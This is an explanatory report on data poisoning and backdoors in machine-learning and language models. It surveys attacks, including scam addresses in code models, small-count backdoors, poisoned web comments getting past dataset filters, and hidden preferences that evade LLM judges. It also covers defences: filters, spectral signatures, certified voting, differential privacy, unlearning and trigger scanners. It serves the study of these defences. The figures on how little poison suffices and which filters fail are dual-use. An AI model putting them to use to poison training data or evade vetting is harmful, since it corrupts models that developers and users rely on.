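They then collected 1,377 requests that had led all four models to produce malicious addresses and tried them on seven newer models, which did the same for 13% to 47% of the requests. Chen and colleagues warn that these figures don't show how often ordinary programmers would encounter the problem, because they chose requests that had already caused it. Some requests named a scam site, so a model could have copied the address, but GPT-5 also produced a malicious address for 213 of the 1,035 requests that didn't name one, or about a fifth.

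The models had no web search, so they must have learned these addresses in training or made them up. A model might invent some of the same addresses as scammers, who choose names that sound official. But chance is unlikely to explain so many working scam addresses, and Chen and colleagues conclude that scam material has contaminated the training data on a large scale, though they couldn't inspect that data to confirm it. It is also unclear whether the scammers were trying to influence AI models, because false instructions on a popular site can fool human programmers too.

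### No confirmed attack on a commercial model

No public report from 2025 or 2026 appears to confirm that someone corrupted a commercial model by planting poisoned records in its pretraining data. Warnings to businesses and armed forces have become common, but they are based mostly on laboratory work. ITPro's article on companies' own records cites experiments, and so does much of ExecutiveGov's *Securing Defense AI Against Data Manipulation*, which covers the US military's growing use of commercial models.

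The lack of a confirmed case is only weak evidence that no attack has succeeded. To prove that particular documents changed a model, someone would need to find them in the training data and, ideally, train a second model without them. Outsiders can do neither for most commercial models, and a developer that found such documents might not announce it.

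## Can checking a very large dataset find the bad records?

None of these attacks would matter if developers could find the poisoned records before training. Researchers call checking the data for them vetting, or data sanitisation. Suppose a developer has 250 million documents and an attacker has planted 250 of them, the number that created a backdoor in Souly and colleagues' language models. The developer then has to find one bad document in every million.

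### Audits and filters

People could read a random sample. If they read 100,000 documents and always recognise poison, they have about a 9.5% chance of finding at least one poisoned document. For a 95% chance, they would need to read about 3 million. At a minute each, that is 50,000 hours of reading, or about 25 years' work for one person, and they would probably find only about three of the 250. Even one would be useful, because the developer might learn from it what to search for.

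A program can check every document. Suppose a dataset of 250 million documents contains 250 poisoned ones, and a filter catches 99% of the poisoned documents and wrongly flags 0.1% of the clean ones. It flags about 250,000 clean documents and 247 or 248 poisoned ones, so only about one flagged document in 1,000 is poisoned. Checking each flagged document by hand is impractical for a developer who keeps adding data, but it is unnecessary because the developer can discard them all. This removes about 0.1% of the data and leaves two or three poisoned documents. Developers routinely discard a much larger share when preparing data. *L20-Edu-135M* (2026) reports that the developers of a small language model kept 2,961,947 of 9,653,444 candidate records, or about 31%.

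False alarms therefore matter much less than the share of the poison that the filter catches. An attacker who wants 250 documents to get through has to plant about 25,000 if the filter catches 99%, but only 266 if it catches 6%. Even 25,000 would be just 0.01% of the dataset. An adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and designs the poisoned records to evade it, may lower the catch rate, so the 99% figure is useful only if it holds against such an attacker.

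### Range and outlier tests

A range test rejects impossible values, such as an exam mark of 400. It can stop a single extreme record from doubling a mean, but it misses false values within the permitted range. An outlier test flags records that differ too much from the others, such as those far from the centre of their class.

Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, worked out how much damage an attacker could still do after an outlier test. Suppose there are n clean records and the attacker adds εn poisoned ones, all of which pass the test. The owner's software picks the model with the lowest total loss, so that total can't exceed the total for any other model, θ. At worst, every poisoned record is the permitted record that θ fits most badly. Losses are never negative, so

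average clean loss of the fitted model ≤ average clean loss of θ + ε × (highest loss of any permitted record under θ).

This holds for every θ, so the owner can search for the θ that makes the right-hand side smallest. A stricter test permits fewer records and reduces the last term. The result, called a certificate, is a limit on the damage from any attack of that size, including attacks nobody has thought of.

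The certificate is only approximate in practice. It assumes that the model does about as well on new records as on its training data, and that the test doesn't discard important clean records. It also doesn't cover neural networks, because their training may stop well short of the lowest possible loss.

Steinhardt and colleagues applied the method to support vector machines, classifiers that leave the widest possible gap between two classes. They first gave the outlier test the true centre of each class, which a real owner wouldn't know, and then made the test estimate the centres from the poisoned data.

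| Data | Clean training records | Poisoned records per 100 clean | Error before attack | Error, true centres | Error, estimated centres |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 1 and 7 | 13,007 | 30 | 1% | At most 4% | 40% |
| Dogs and fish | 1,800 | 30 | 1% | At most 4% | 22% |
| IMDB reviews | 25,000 | 3 | 12% | 23% | Not reported |

With the true centres, the certificates guaranteed errors of no more than about 7% for the digits and 10% for the dogs and fish, even though poisoned records made up 23% of the enlarged datasets. The reviews were much easier to attack. They contained 89,527 different words, most of which have little to do with whether the reviewer liked the film, so an attacker could change a review a great deal without moving it suspiciously far from the centre of its class.

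The last column is more worrying for a real owner because a test that learns what is normal from the data it is checking is itself a fitted model, which the attacker can also poison. The digits data stayed safe with up to five poisoned records per 100 clean ones, but with 30, the poison moved the estimated centres so far that the test accepted records it should have rejected.

A year later, the same three researchers tested a wider set of filters against an adaptive attacker. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, tried five, which removed records that

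- lay far from the centre of their class,
- lay far from that centre along the line joining the two classes,
- fitted badly with a model trained on all the data,
- departed from the main patterns of variation in the data, or
- lay far from their nearest neighbours.

Each filter discarded the most suspicious 5% of each class. The filters ran separately, and the attack had to succeed against all of them. The attacker knew the clean training data, the test records and the owner's training procedure, and could add three poisoned records for every 100 clean ones. Adding about 124 messages to 4,137 e-mails raised a spam classifier's error rate from 3% to 24%. Adding 750 reviews to 25,000 from IMDB raised the error rate of a model trained on them from 12% to 29%.

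None of the older attacks that Koh and colleagues tried got past these filters, so an owner who had tested the filters only against published attacks would have thought them reliable. Outlier tests work well on accidental errors, which usually arise independently, but an attacker can plan all the poisoned records together. Koh and colleagues also found that poisoned records don't have to fit the final model badly, which is a problem for defences such as TRIM that assume the records with the largest errors are the bad ones.

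A person might still have noticed the poisoned e-mails, because the software treated each e-mail as a list of word counts and the poisoned lists might not correspond to any grammatical message. These were also availability attacks, which need a sizeable share of the data. At three poisoned documents for every 100 clean ones, a dataset of 250 million would need about 7.5 million poisoned documents, so the experiment doesn't show that a much smaller backdoor attack would get past a filter.

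### Duplicate removal and text-quality filters

Developers of language models already clean their data, mainly to improve the model and save computing time. *PLLuM* (2025) describes a typical procedure, used for a family of Polish models. Software removes exact and near-exact copies, documents that are too short or in the wrong language, and text with high perplexity, which means it is hard to predict. Another program, trained on 2,520 documents that people had labelled good or bad, classifies documents by quality.

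Removing duplicates should catch an attacker who posts the same page thousands of times, but not one whose documents all differ. A perplexity filter might catch the documents in Souly and colleagues' experiment, since they ended in random tokens, but it gives no grounds for rejecting false claims written in fluent prose.

Graf and colleagues measured how much poisoned text gets through the filters used to build Dolma 3, a public dataset. They copied pages with comment sections from Common Crawl and replaced the comments in the copies with poisoned questions and answers. Rules about length, repetition and similar features let through 28.8% of the pages. Of those, 40.4% passed the language checks, and 47.1% of the pages that passed the language checks also passed the quality check. Only 5.5% of the original set passed all three stages. Removing duplicates made no further difference.

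The filters removed poison mainly because they removed most pages, poisoned or not. They discarded 94.5% of the poisoned pages, compared with 99% in the earlier example, but they also discarded 92.8% of the pages when the original comments were still in place. The share of poison among the surviving pages would therefore fall by only about a quarter.

Graf and colleagues estimate that about 0.13% of attempts across the web would put a poisoned page into the dataset. The estimate allows for the many pages that have no comments and for text-extraction software that sometimes drops comments. At that rate, getting 250 pages in would take roughly 190,000 attempts, which they think automated commenting could manage. They made no live attempts, for fear of harming real websites, and spam protection might block many real attempts. Other developers' filters may also be stricter.

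Some developers have a language model rewrite web text before training on it. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed gibberish and repeated instructions but left the meaning of about two-thirds of false claims intact. A bad record that gets through doesn't always have a lasting effect. Graf and colleagues also trained a model with 1.3 billion parameters on data in which 0.1% of the tokens came from text favouring one company over a rival. This made the model prefer that company 19 percentage points more often, but after further training on clean instructions, the increase was less than three points.

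### Screening by language models

A language model can analyse a document's meaning, so it might detect poison that simpler filters miss. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, first tested this on a crude backdoor whose poisoned examples contained an odd invented word. A language model used as a judge caught every poisoned example, and so did a simple check for unusually frequent words.

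The judge also flagged 7.8% of the examples in a separate clean dataset. At that rate, a collection of 250 million documents would produce nearly 20 million false alarms. A developer who already discards two-thirds of the available text might accept losing those documents, but running a language model over every document would be expensive.

Draganov and colleagues then tested much subtler poison. They used a language model with a hidden preference for a person, religion or country to write short answers to ordinary questions. They then removed every answer in which their checks found any sign of that preference. One of the remaining examples converts a temperature from Celsius to Fahrenheit. Other models fine-tuned on the remaining data still often picked up the preference. The table shows how much of the poison different filters caught.

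| Hidden preference | Word-frequency check | Language-model judge | Judge told how the attack works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 4.1% | 0.3% | 1.4% |
| Ronald Reagan | 4.3% | 0.1% | 2.3% |
| Stalin | 4.2% | 1.1% | 2.8% |
| United Kingdom | 5.1% | 1.2% | 5.8% |

When the judge had not been told about the attack, it flagged a smaller share of the poisoned examples than of the clean ones. Telling it about the attack helped only a little. After the judge filtered the data, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 still named the United Kingdom as its favourite in 56% of tests, compared with 50% when the researchers removed a tenth of the examples at random. Having another model reword every answer reduced the figure only to 44%.

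A judge can do much better when it can recognise something in the poison. In another test, Draganov and colleagues mixed 1,035 examples containing a hidden code with 1,035 clean ones and gave the judge the key to the code. It removed all the coded examples and kept all the clean ones. Developers rarely have such information about an attack.

*The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports similar failures with poisoned examples that looked like ordinary, relevant training material. It tested a language-model judge and three programs that look for anomalous text. Most of the combinations it tried detected no poisoned examples.

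These results are strong evidence that harmful training data can look harmless, but weaker evidence that a small amount of it can corrupt a model. In Draganov and colleagues' main experiments, every fine-tuning example was poisoned. When they mixed in clean examples, the proportion of poisoned examples mattered more than the number, and 2,000 in 5,000 worked about as well as 4,000 in 10,000. Planting the same preference with 250 poisoned documents among 250 million would probably be much harder.

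### Looking inside the network

Poisoned records that look normal to a reader may still produce unusual internal measurements in a network trained on them. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) used this idea in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* to find backdoors in image classifiers. If mislabelled pictures of planes all contain the same small mark, the network learns to treat the mark as strong evidence for the wrong label. Its internal measurements of those pictures then differ from those of genuine ones.

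The method first trains a network on the suspect data. A late layer of the network produces a list of numbers for each image. Within each class, the method subtracts the class average from these lists and finds the direction in which they vary most. It then scores each image by the square of its distance from the average in that direction. The owner removes the images with the highest scores and trains a new network on the rest.

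Tran and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training pictures in ten classes. They added 250 or 500 poisoned pictures to one class, about 0.5% or 1% of the whole dataset. In nine of the 16 runs they highlight, the method removed every poisoned picture. In the worst run it left 57 of the 250 poisoned pictures, but retraining still cut the trigger's success rate from 74% to 2%. Applying the same calculation directly to the pixels didn't work.

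The method also worked on a combined class of cats and dogs, where the genuine pictures were more varied. But the owner has to guess the maximum number of poisoned records and doesn't know which class contains them, so the procedure removes pictures from every class. With a guess of 250, it removes 375 from each, or about 7.5% of the dataset.

A very small poison share is harder to detect this way, because the poisoned records add little to the overall variation. Tran and colleagues prove that the method can separate the two groups if

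(distance between their averages)² ≥ 6σ²/ε,

where σ is an upper limit on the standard deviation within each group in any direction, and ε is the poison share. With a share of 5%, the averages must be about 11σ apart. With one poisoned document in a million, they must be about 2,450σ apart. The method may work at shorter distances than the proof requires, but the success with CIFAR-10 is a poor guide to finding 250 documents in a web archive. Training text for language models also doesn't come in neat classes, which would make each group smaller and the poison's share of it larger.

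Spectral signatures can fail even when the share of poisoned data is high. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) reports tests with 100 poisoned images among 800, in which the defence was told which class to check. It flagged 135 images, but in most tests none of them was poisoned, and in the best case it found about half the poison. The paper attributes this to the network's measurements of clean and poisoned images being too close together. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) examines the method in models that process computer code, where poisoning 1% of the data was enough for every backdoor tested to work every time.

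Activation clustering, which Bryant Chen and others proposed in 2018, starts from the same internal measurements, also called activations. It sorts the records in each class into groups and treats a small, distinct group as suspicious. Like other clustering methods, it can mistake a genuine minority for poison, and an attacker might be able to blur the division between groups by adding a few points between them. This would be harder than adding points to ordinary data, because the attacker chooses only the records and the network determines their activations.

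Neither activation clustering nor spectral signatures stopped the hidden preferences in *Phantom Transfer*. A smaller version of GPT-4.1 still named the preferred subject in 30–64% of tests after activation clustering and in 36–78% after spectral signatures. The test was harsh on both methods, because they are designed to find a poisoned minority among clean records and these datasets had no clean records. Draganov and colleagues also trained a classifier on examples of the poison, which no real developer would have. Filtering with it still failed to stop three of the four attacks.

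### Tracing a bad answer to its source

A developer who sees a model give a suspicious answer can work backwards to the records that caused it. If the answer contains something distinctive, such as the address of a scam website, a text search of the training data may find them. Otherwise the developer could estimate each record's effect with influence functions, which Koh and Liang used to show how strongly a few patients' records affected one prediction.

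Tran and colleagues point out that influence functions don't directly help with backdoors, because a backdoored model makes no unusual mistakes on ordinary inputs. Someone has to come across the trigger before there is a mistake to trace. Tracing is therefore better suited to cleaning up after an attack than to preventing one, and cleaning up a large model may mean retraining it from scratch.

Tracing is easier when a chatbot looks up documents as it answers, because only a few could be responsible. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026) describes a method that caught more than 90% of these attacks with nearly all the models tested. It can also be set to keep the false-alarm rate below 10%. But a rate near 10% would be useless for finding 250 bad documents among 250 million, because it would wrongly flag up to 25 million.

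### What hashes and provenance can prove

A developer can also check a record's origin instead of its contents. Some image datasets now come with hashes of their pictures. Almost any change to a file changes its hash, so a developer can use these hashes to detect pictures that the new owner of a lapsed domain has replaced. This works only if the dataset's builders recorded the hashes before the domain changed owners.

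A hash can show that a record hasn't changed since the hash was made, but not that the record was accurate then. If a copy of Wikipedia captures a false edit, the copy will still match its hash. A digital signature adds evidence of who approved the file, and a provenance record lists where it came from and who has changed it. Both depend on the honesty and care of the people involved. The US National Security Agency wrote *AI Data Security* (2025) with the FBI and cybersecurity agencies from the US, Britain, Australia and New Zealand. It makes the same point about information attached to media files, which can help to establish where a file came from but not whether its content is true.

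The guidance also says that hashes offer little help with ordinary web pages. Pages change for good reasons, and nobody has approved an original version to compare them with. The guidance suggests trusting a picture and its caption only if they appear together on many websites. That would make poisoning harder for a lone attacker, but the Pravda network has about 150 websites and could pass the test even if the required number were fairly high.

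Provenance is still useful when developers treat sources differently. Graf and colleagues suggest removing comments before training, giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account, and comparing copies of a page from different dates to find newly added text. These measures don't require software to judge whether a statement is true. A good provenance record also lets a developer who finds one poisoned document remove everything else from the same source.

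### Official guidance

The same guidance also recommends using reliable sources and signed datasets, checking the hash of every download, detecting outliers and removing near-duplicates. The guidance is voluntary, but the US cybersecurity agency's announcement, *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (CISA, 2025), encourages defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure to review it.

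The guidance calls removing malicious data at the scale of the web "a best-effort endeavor" and says it is impractical to prescribe exact methods. It advises organisations not to use web data they can't check properly until better ways of establishing trust exist. Few organisations could build a large language model if they followed this advice, but a hospital or bank could follow it when training a smaller model on its own records.

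The guidance recommends adding clean data to outnumber a small number of poisoned examples. This helps against availability attacks, but Souly and colleagues reported five months later that adding far more clean text hardly affected the number of poisoned documents needed for a backdoor. The guidance also says that a sudden change in a model's performance is more likely to indicate an attack than a gradual one, but a backdoor may cause no change in performance.

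The guidance also exaggerates one risk. It says an attacker could poison up to 6.5% of Wikipedia by timing edits well, but the figure it cites from Carlini and colleagues is the share of well-timed edits that would succeed.

### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act classes some software used in hiring and in medical devices as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 15*, which covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, requires high-risk systems to withstand attempts by outsiders to alter their behaviour. Where appropriate, developers must prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning. The same duty covers tampering with pre-trained components, so a company that builds a high-risk system on someone else's language model has to consider that model as well as its own data.

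Article 10 of the Act covers data and data governance. The Act's introductory text, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, says the requirements for high-risk systems should cover the quality and relevance of their datasets. Poor-quality data can therefore be a legal problem even if nobody planted it.

According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*, these duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to products covered by the safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices. Article 15 requires measures appropriate to the circumstances and the risks, but it doesn't set a minimum share of poisoned records that a filter must catch, so developers and regulators will have to decide how much checking is enough.

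## What limits the damage when bad records stay in the data?

Almost any check will miss some poisoned records, so model owners also need training methods that tolerate some bad data and ways to repair a model afterwards. Trimming, one such method, leaves out the records that fit worst. But it scores each record separately, and poisoned records often do their damage as a group. When each record has many measurements, the group can do a lot of damage even though every record in it looks normal.

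### Small errors in thousands of measurements

Suppose each clean record has 10,000 independent measurements with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. An attacker replaces 1% of the records with ones whose measurements are all 1. Checking one measurement at a time won't find them, because about a third of clean values are at least that far from 0. Checking each record's overall distance from the centre won't either, because that distance is √10,000, or 100, for a poisoned record and about the same for a typical clean one.

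The poisoned records raise the mean of each measurement by only 0.01, but over 10,000 measurements these errors put the estimated centre 1 unit from the true one. Using the median of each measurement instead gives an error of about 1.3. In both cases, the error grows in proportion to ε√d, where ε is the poison share and d is the number of measurements. According to *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2019), most natural ways of extending the median to many dimensions have this flaw. The Tukey median avoids it, but takes far too long to calculate when there are many measurements.

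*Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* (2016) was one of two papers that introduced faster methods without the flaw. These methods work because poisoned records can move the mean far only if most of them shift it in roughly the same direction, which makes the data vary unusually widely in that direction. In the example, adding up each record's 10,000 measurements and dividing by 100 gives it a single score. The clean scores have a standard deviation of 1, but every poisoned record scores 100, so the variance of all the scores is about 100 instead of 1.

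A method called filtering finds the direction in which the records vary most. If the variance there is no larger than clean data would produce, it returns the ordinary mean. Otherwise, it removes or gives less weight to the records furthest out in that direction, then repeats the check. To move the mean by a distance δ, a share ε of poisoned records must lie about δ/ε away on average, which adds about δ²/ε to the variance. An attacker can therefore move the mean only a small distance without triggering the filter.

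Filtering doesn't have to remove every poisoned record. If only one record in a million were poisoned, the variance in the example would rise by 0.01, which is too little to notice, but the mean would move by only 0.0001. With so few poisoned records, a backdoor is more dangerous than an attack on the mean because it can work without moving any average very far.

If the clean data have a standard deviation of at most σ in every direction, these methods keep the error within a fixed multiple of σ√ε, however many measurements each record contains. Diakonikolas and Kane show that, without stronger assumptions about the clean data, other methods can improve on this only by reducing the multiple. As with Li and colleagues' robust optimisation method, the limit shrinks only if the poison share ε falls, and the number of records needed grows roughly in proportion to d/ε.

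The early algorithms were not ready for practical use. *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (2017) reports that a simple version of the 2016 algorithm removed no outliers in many realistic tests. The paper's improved version had an error almost indistinguishable from ordinary sampling noise.

### Sever and the pull of each record

*Sever* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2018) applies filtering to models fitted by minimising a loss. It uses each record's gradient, or pull on the model's adjustable numbers. When the loss is at its minimum, these pulls cancel out. If a few poisoned records have moved the model, the clean records must be pulling it back, and each poisoned record must be pulling much harder to balance them. If 1% of the records are poisoned, their average pull is 99 times that of the clean ones.

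Sever fits the model as usual and calculates every record's gradient. It then finds the direction in which the gradients vary most, removes the records furthest from the average in that direction, and fits the model again. It can repeat this several times.

Sever's guarantee resembles the one for the mean. If the clean gradients have a standard deviation of at most σ in every direction, Sever has at least a 90% chance of finding a model where the slope of the true loss is no more than a fixed multiple of σ√ε, plus a small allowance for imprecise fitting. This limit doesn't grow with the number of parameters. For a bowl-shaped loss, it limits how much worse the model can be than the best one. A neural network's loss can be nearly flat even where the model is poor, so the guarantee is less useful for neural networks.

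Diakonikolas and colleagues tested the Sever defence on a spam filter trained on 4,137 e-mails, using an attack that Koh and colleagues had designed to get past outlier tests. Without poison, the filter's error rate was 3%. With 1% poison, or about 41 e-mails, the worst of 96 versions of the attack raised the error rate to 7.3% when Sever was used and to 13.4–20.5% when simpler defences were used.

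With 3% poison, Sever's error rate reached 13.5%. Some poisoned e-mails had no gradient at first because the corrupted filter classified them correctly, and they began to do damage only after Sever had removed others. Six of the 48 attacks at this level caused much larger errors than the rest, and a third round of removal brought the error rate for all six down to 7.4% or less. But Diakonikolas and colleagues added that round after seeing the failure, and the owner of a real filter wouldn't know how many rounds were enough. The researchers also chose the most damaging versions of an existing attack, which is a weaker test than designing a new one against Sever.

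The second task was to predict how drug compounds affect a protein, using a model trained on 3,084 records with 410 measurements each. With 10% poison, the mean squared error was 1.42 with Sever and 1.51–2.33 with the alternatives, compared with 1.23 on clean data. Most of the alternatives did worse than removing nothing, because they mainly discarded good records and so increased the poison's influence.

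### Many models and a vote

An owner can also limit how many models each poisoned record affects. In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) divide the training data into k parts, train a separate model on each and use the models' most common answer. The part a record joins depends only on its contents, so adding a record doesn't move any others and affects only one model.

Suppose there are 1,000 models, of which 620 vote for one answer, 300 for the runner-up and 80 for others. In the worst case, each poisoned record switches one vote from the leader to the runner-up and reduces the lead of 320 by two. After 159 switches, the leader is still ahead by 461 to 459. The 160th produces a tie, which the leader might lose, so fewer than 160 added records cannot change the answer. The general certificate is

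poisoned records tolerated = (votes for leader − votes for runner-up) / 2,

rounded down, after subtracting one vote from the lead if the leader would lose a tie.

An altered record counts twice, because the change can move it from one part to another. The certificate for this vote therefore covers at most 79 altered records if the leader loses ties.

The owner doesn't need clean data to calculate the certificate. If an attacker added fewer than 160 of the records in the current dataset, removing them couldn't change the answer, so the answer is the same as it would have been without the attack. That answer may still be wrong, because the certificate guarantees only that the added records didn't change it. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that this protection also covers backdoors, provided the trigger has no effect on models trained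 on clean data.

The difficulty is that each model learns from very little data. The table shows Levine and Feizi's results. The last column gives the number of images that could be added or removed while the method still guaranteed correct answers on half the test images.

| Data | Training images | Models | Accuracy | Images tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 60,000 | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 |
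| Handwritten digits | 60,000 | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 |
| Traffic signs | 39,209 | 50 | 89.2% | 20 |
| Traffic signs | 39,209 | 100 | 55.9% | 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 250 | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 1,000 | 44.5% | None |

A vote among k models can never tolerate more than k/2 poisoned records, so adding models raises that limit. But on the harder tasks, the individual models became so inaccurate that they no longer agreed, and the certificates shrank. With 1,000 models on CIFAR-10, fewer than half the answers were correct even without an attack.

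Levine and Feizi's method did much better on CIFAR-10 when the attacker could change only labels, because all 1,000 models could then learn from every picture without its label. It was 89% accurate, and for half the test images it tolerated up to 392 changed labels.

*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) obtains stronger certificates by using each record in several models. There may be little room for further improvement. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that, if an unproven conjecture is correct, partition and vote is already within a constant factor of the best possible protection, as long as the models learn as efficiently as possible from few records.

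### Why voting is expensive for language models

If the training data were split among 1,000 models that vote on each answer, the leading answer would have to be more than 500 votes ahead to withstand 250 poisoned documents, so about 750 models would have to agree. Souly and colleagues trained their largest model on 260 billion tokens. Split 1,000 ways, that would give each model 260 million tokens, enough for only 13 million parameters by the usual rule of 20 tokens per parameter. Larger models would still have little text to learn from, and the owner would have to run all 1,000 for every answer.

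Votes on long answers are also harder to certify. Each token depends on those before it, so a change near the beginning can alter everything that follows. In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) trained groups of 20 models, with 1 to 4 billion parameters each, on people's preferences between answers. Against one poisoned record, the basic voting method could guarantee only about the first six tokens of an answer. Guaranteeing only that an attacker can't produce one particular harmful answer is easier, and their method could do this for the first 20 to 25 tokens.

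Stronger results came from 500 copies of a 1-billion-parameter model, each fine-tuned on 100 examples of choosing the right software tool for a request. For the median request, an attacker would have to poison at least 249 of the 50,000 examples, or 0.5%, to make the group choose another tool. The group was right 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning. Training took less than two hours on one graphics processor, but each answer took 150 seconds instead of 0.3 for a single model. Fine-tuning only the last three layers of each copy made answers up to 5.9 times as fast, but accuracy fell to 54% and the minimum number of poisoned examples for the median request fell to 163. Running the copies in parallel would restore the original speed but require much more hardware.

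These certificates cover only the fine-tuning data. All 500 copies start from the same pretrained model, so a backdoor planted during pretraining would be in all of them and could determine the result of the vote.

Voting can also help where no useful certificate applies. Ghitu and Wicker poisoned 10% of the preference data, enough to reach all 20 models in a group. The attack succeeded in up to 49% of tests on a single model, but in less than 6% of tests on any group. An attack designed to defeat the vote might succeed more often.

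### Limiting how much one record can change

Differential privacy is a way of training models so that they reveal little about any person in the data, and it also limits poisoning. Training includes deliberate randomness, so the same data can produce different models. Adding or removing one record can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most a fixed factor. For a neural network, developers usually achieve this by capping the size of each record's gradient and adding random noise to every parameter update.

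With m poisoned records, the probability can change by a factor of at most Fᵐ. Suppose F is 1.1, and training on clean data has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a model that approves a particular fraudulent payment. With one poisoned record, the chance is at most 1.1 in a million, and with ten it is at most 2.6 in a million. With 100, the limit is about 1.4%. Beyond 144 poisoned records, the limit exceeds 100%, so the guarantee no longer restricts the chance, although a particular attack may still fail. Many practical versions also allow a small probability that the limit doesn't hold, which grows with the number of poisoned records.

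The guarantee depends on the number of poisoned records, not their share of the data. To keep the total factor below 10 against 250 poisoned records, F would have to be about 1.009, which would take roughly ten times as much noise as an F of 1.1. That noise makes the model less accurate, especially for small groups with too few records to outweigh it. Strong protection reduces accuracy less in a larger dataset, because there are more clean records to offset the same amount of noise.

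### What a penalty on large weights can do

Regularisation adds a penalty for large weights to the loss, as ridge and LASSO regression do. Farokhi (2020), in *Regularization Helps with Mitigating Poisoning Attacks*, gives a reason to expect this to help. With high probability,

average clean loss ≤ average training loss + L × (s + εD).

ε is the share of records that are poisoned, D measures how far the poisoned records lie from the clean ones, and s allows for the chance that a finite dataset is unrepresentative. L is the maximum rate at which the model's loss can change as a record's values change. For the regression models Farokhi considers, L depends on the size of the weights, so penalising large weights helps reduce the right-hand side.

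The limit is useful when the share of poisoned records is small and the values have a fixed range, but it grows as those records get farther from the clean data. In the example with 10,000 measurements, the poisoned records lie about 100 units from the clean centre, so a 1% share can still contribute about 1 to the term in brackets. The allowance s can also be large, and with ten inputs and outputs in total, halving it can take 1,024 times as many records. Li and colleagues make a similar criticism of some earlier robust optimisation methods, whose guarantees can worsen as the number of measurements grows.

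The earlier straight-line example, in which one poisoned record at (10, −10) changed the slope from 1 to about −0.5, shows a more basic problem. With a penalty of λ times the square of the slope, the fitted slope becomes

−67/(133 + λ).

Increasing the penalty λ moves the slope closer to 0, but no value of λ makes it positive again. At λ = 133, the slope is still −0.25, and the same penalty would reduce the slope fitted to clean data from 1 to 0.2.

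Experiments also suggest that regularisation is not enough by itself. Jagielski and colleagues' attacks succeeded against ridge and LASSO regression, even though both penalise large weights. In Diakonikolas and colleagues' tests of Sever, one attack pushed ridge regression towards weights of zero, so that it would give the same prediction for every record. The penalty can't counter that attack because it also pushes the weights towards zero.

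### Removing poison from a trained model

If an owner discovers poisoned records after training, the most direct remedy is to delete them and train again. Retraining a large model is expensive, and it works only if the owner finds enough of the poison. Suppose an attacker has planted 500 documents and 250 are enough to create a backdoor. If the owner deletes 200, the other 300 can recreate it. Schoepf and Foster (2024) point out in *Potion* that retraining can fail for this reason.

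Further training on clean data takes less compute, but the language-model experiments suggest that it may leave a backdoor in place unless the new examples directly contradict the backdoor behaviour.

Unlearning methods try to remove the effect of chosen records by adjusting the existing model. *MUBox* (2025) tested several on an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, with up to 5,000 poisoned pictures. The results varied widely with the type of attack and the settings, even though the owner knew which pictures were poisoned. When the number of mislabelled pictures rose from 2,500 to 5,000, one method could no longer preserve the model's accuracy. Schoepf and Foster's method needs only some of the poisoned records. They report that it reduced accuracy by 1.4% on average, compared with 5.7% for the method they built on.

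*Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, a 2025 paper by Lu, Pawelczyk and others, reaches a more negative conclusion (listed in Lu, 2025, *Trustworthy Machine Learning with Data in the Wild*). The mixed results in *MUBox* suggest that unlearning can sometimes help when the owner knows exactly which records to remove, but the owner shouldn't assume a backdoor has gone without testing for it.

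### Searching for a hidden trigger

An owner who suspects a backdoor but has no poisoned records to examine can search the model for the backdoor's trigger. Testing every possible trigger would take too long, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 125 trillion three-token triggers, and testing 1,000 a second would take about 4,000 years. Practical searches therefore look for signs of poisoning in the model's output or parameters.

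*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes a Microsoft scanner that works without prior information about the trigger or the planted behaviour. In tests on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, it detected 36 of 41 (88%) with fixed-output backdoors and wrongly flagged none of 13 clean ones. Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. Even if the true rate were 20%, a test of 13 would produce no false alarms about 5% of the time. The scanner may also miss triggers that vary or depend on context.

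*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) detects backdoors by examining how fine-tuning changed a model's parameters. The original test wrongly flagged two of six clean models, both trained with unusually small adjustments. After the researchers rescaled the changes to a standard size, the test flagged none of the six and still detected all 50 backdoored models in that run. They made this correction after seeing the false alarms, so it needs testing on more clean models. Detecting a backdoor was easier than identifying its trigger.

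An owner who can't inspect the model's parameters can only study its answers. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) describes feeding each answer back to the model as its next prompt to see if it eventually produces its own trigger. This found triggers in 2.16% of rounds overall, with two false alarms in 1,185 rounds on clean models. Repeating the same prompt found them in 0.83% of rounds, with no false alarms in 1,200. Results varied widely between models. Feeding answers back found ten triggers in 142 rounds with a Qwen model, but only one in 190 with a Llama model. Both false alarms came from the clean version of that Llama model, one because it had mentioned surveillance cameras in an ordinary answer about image recognition.

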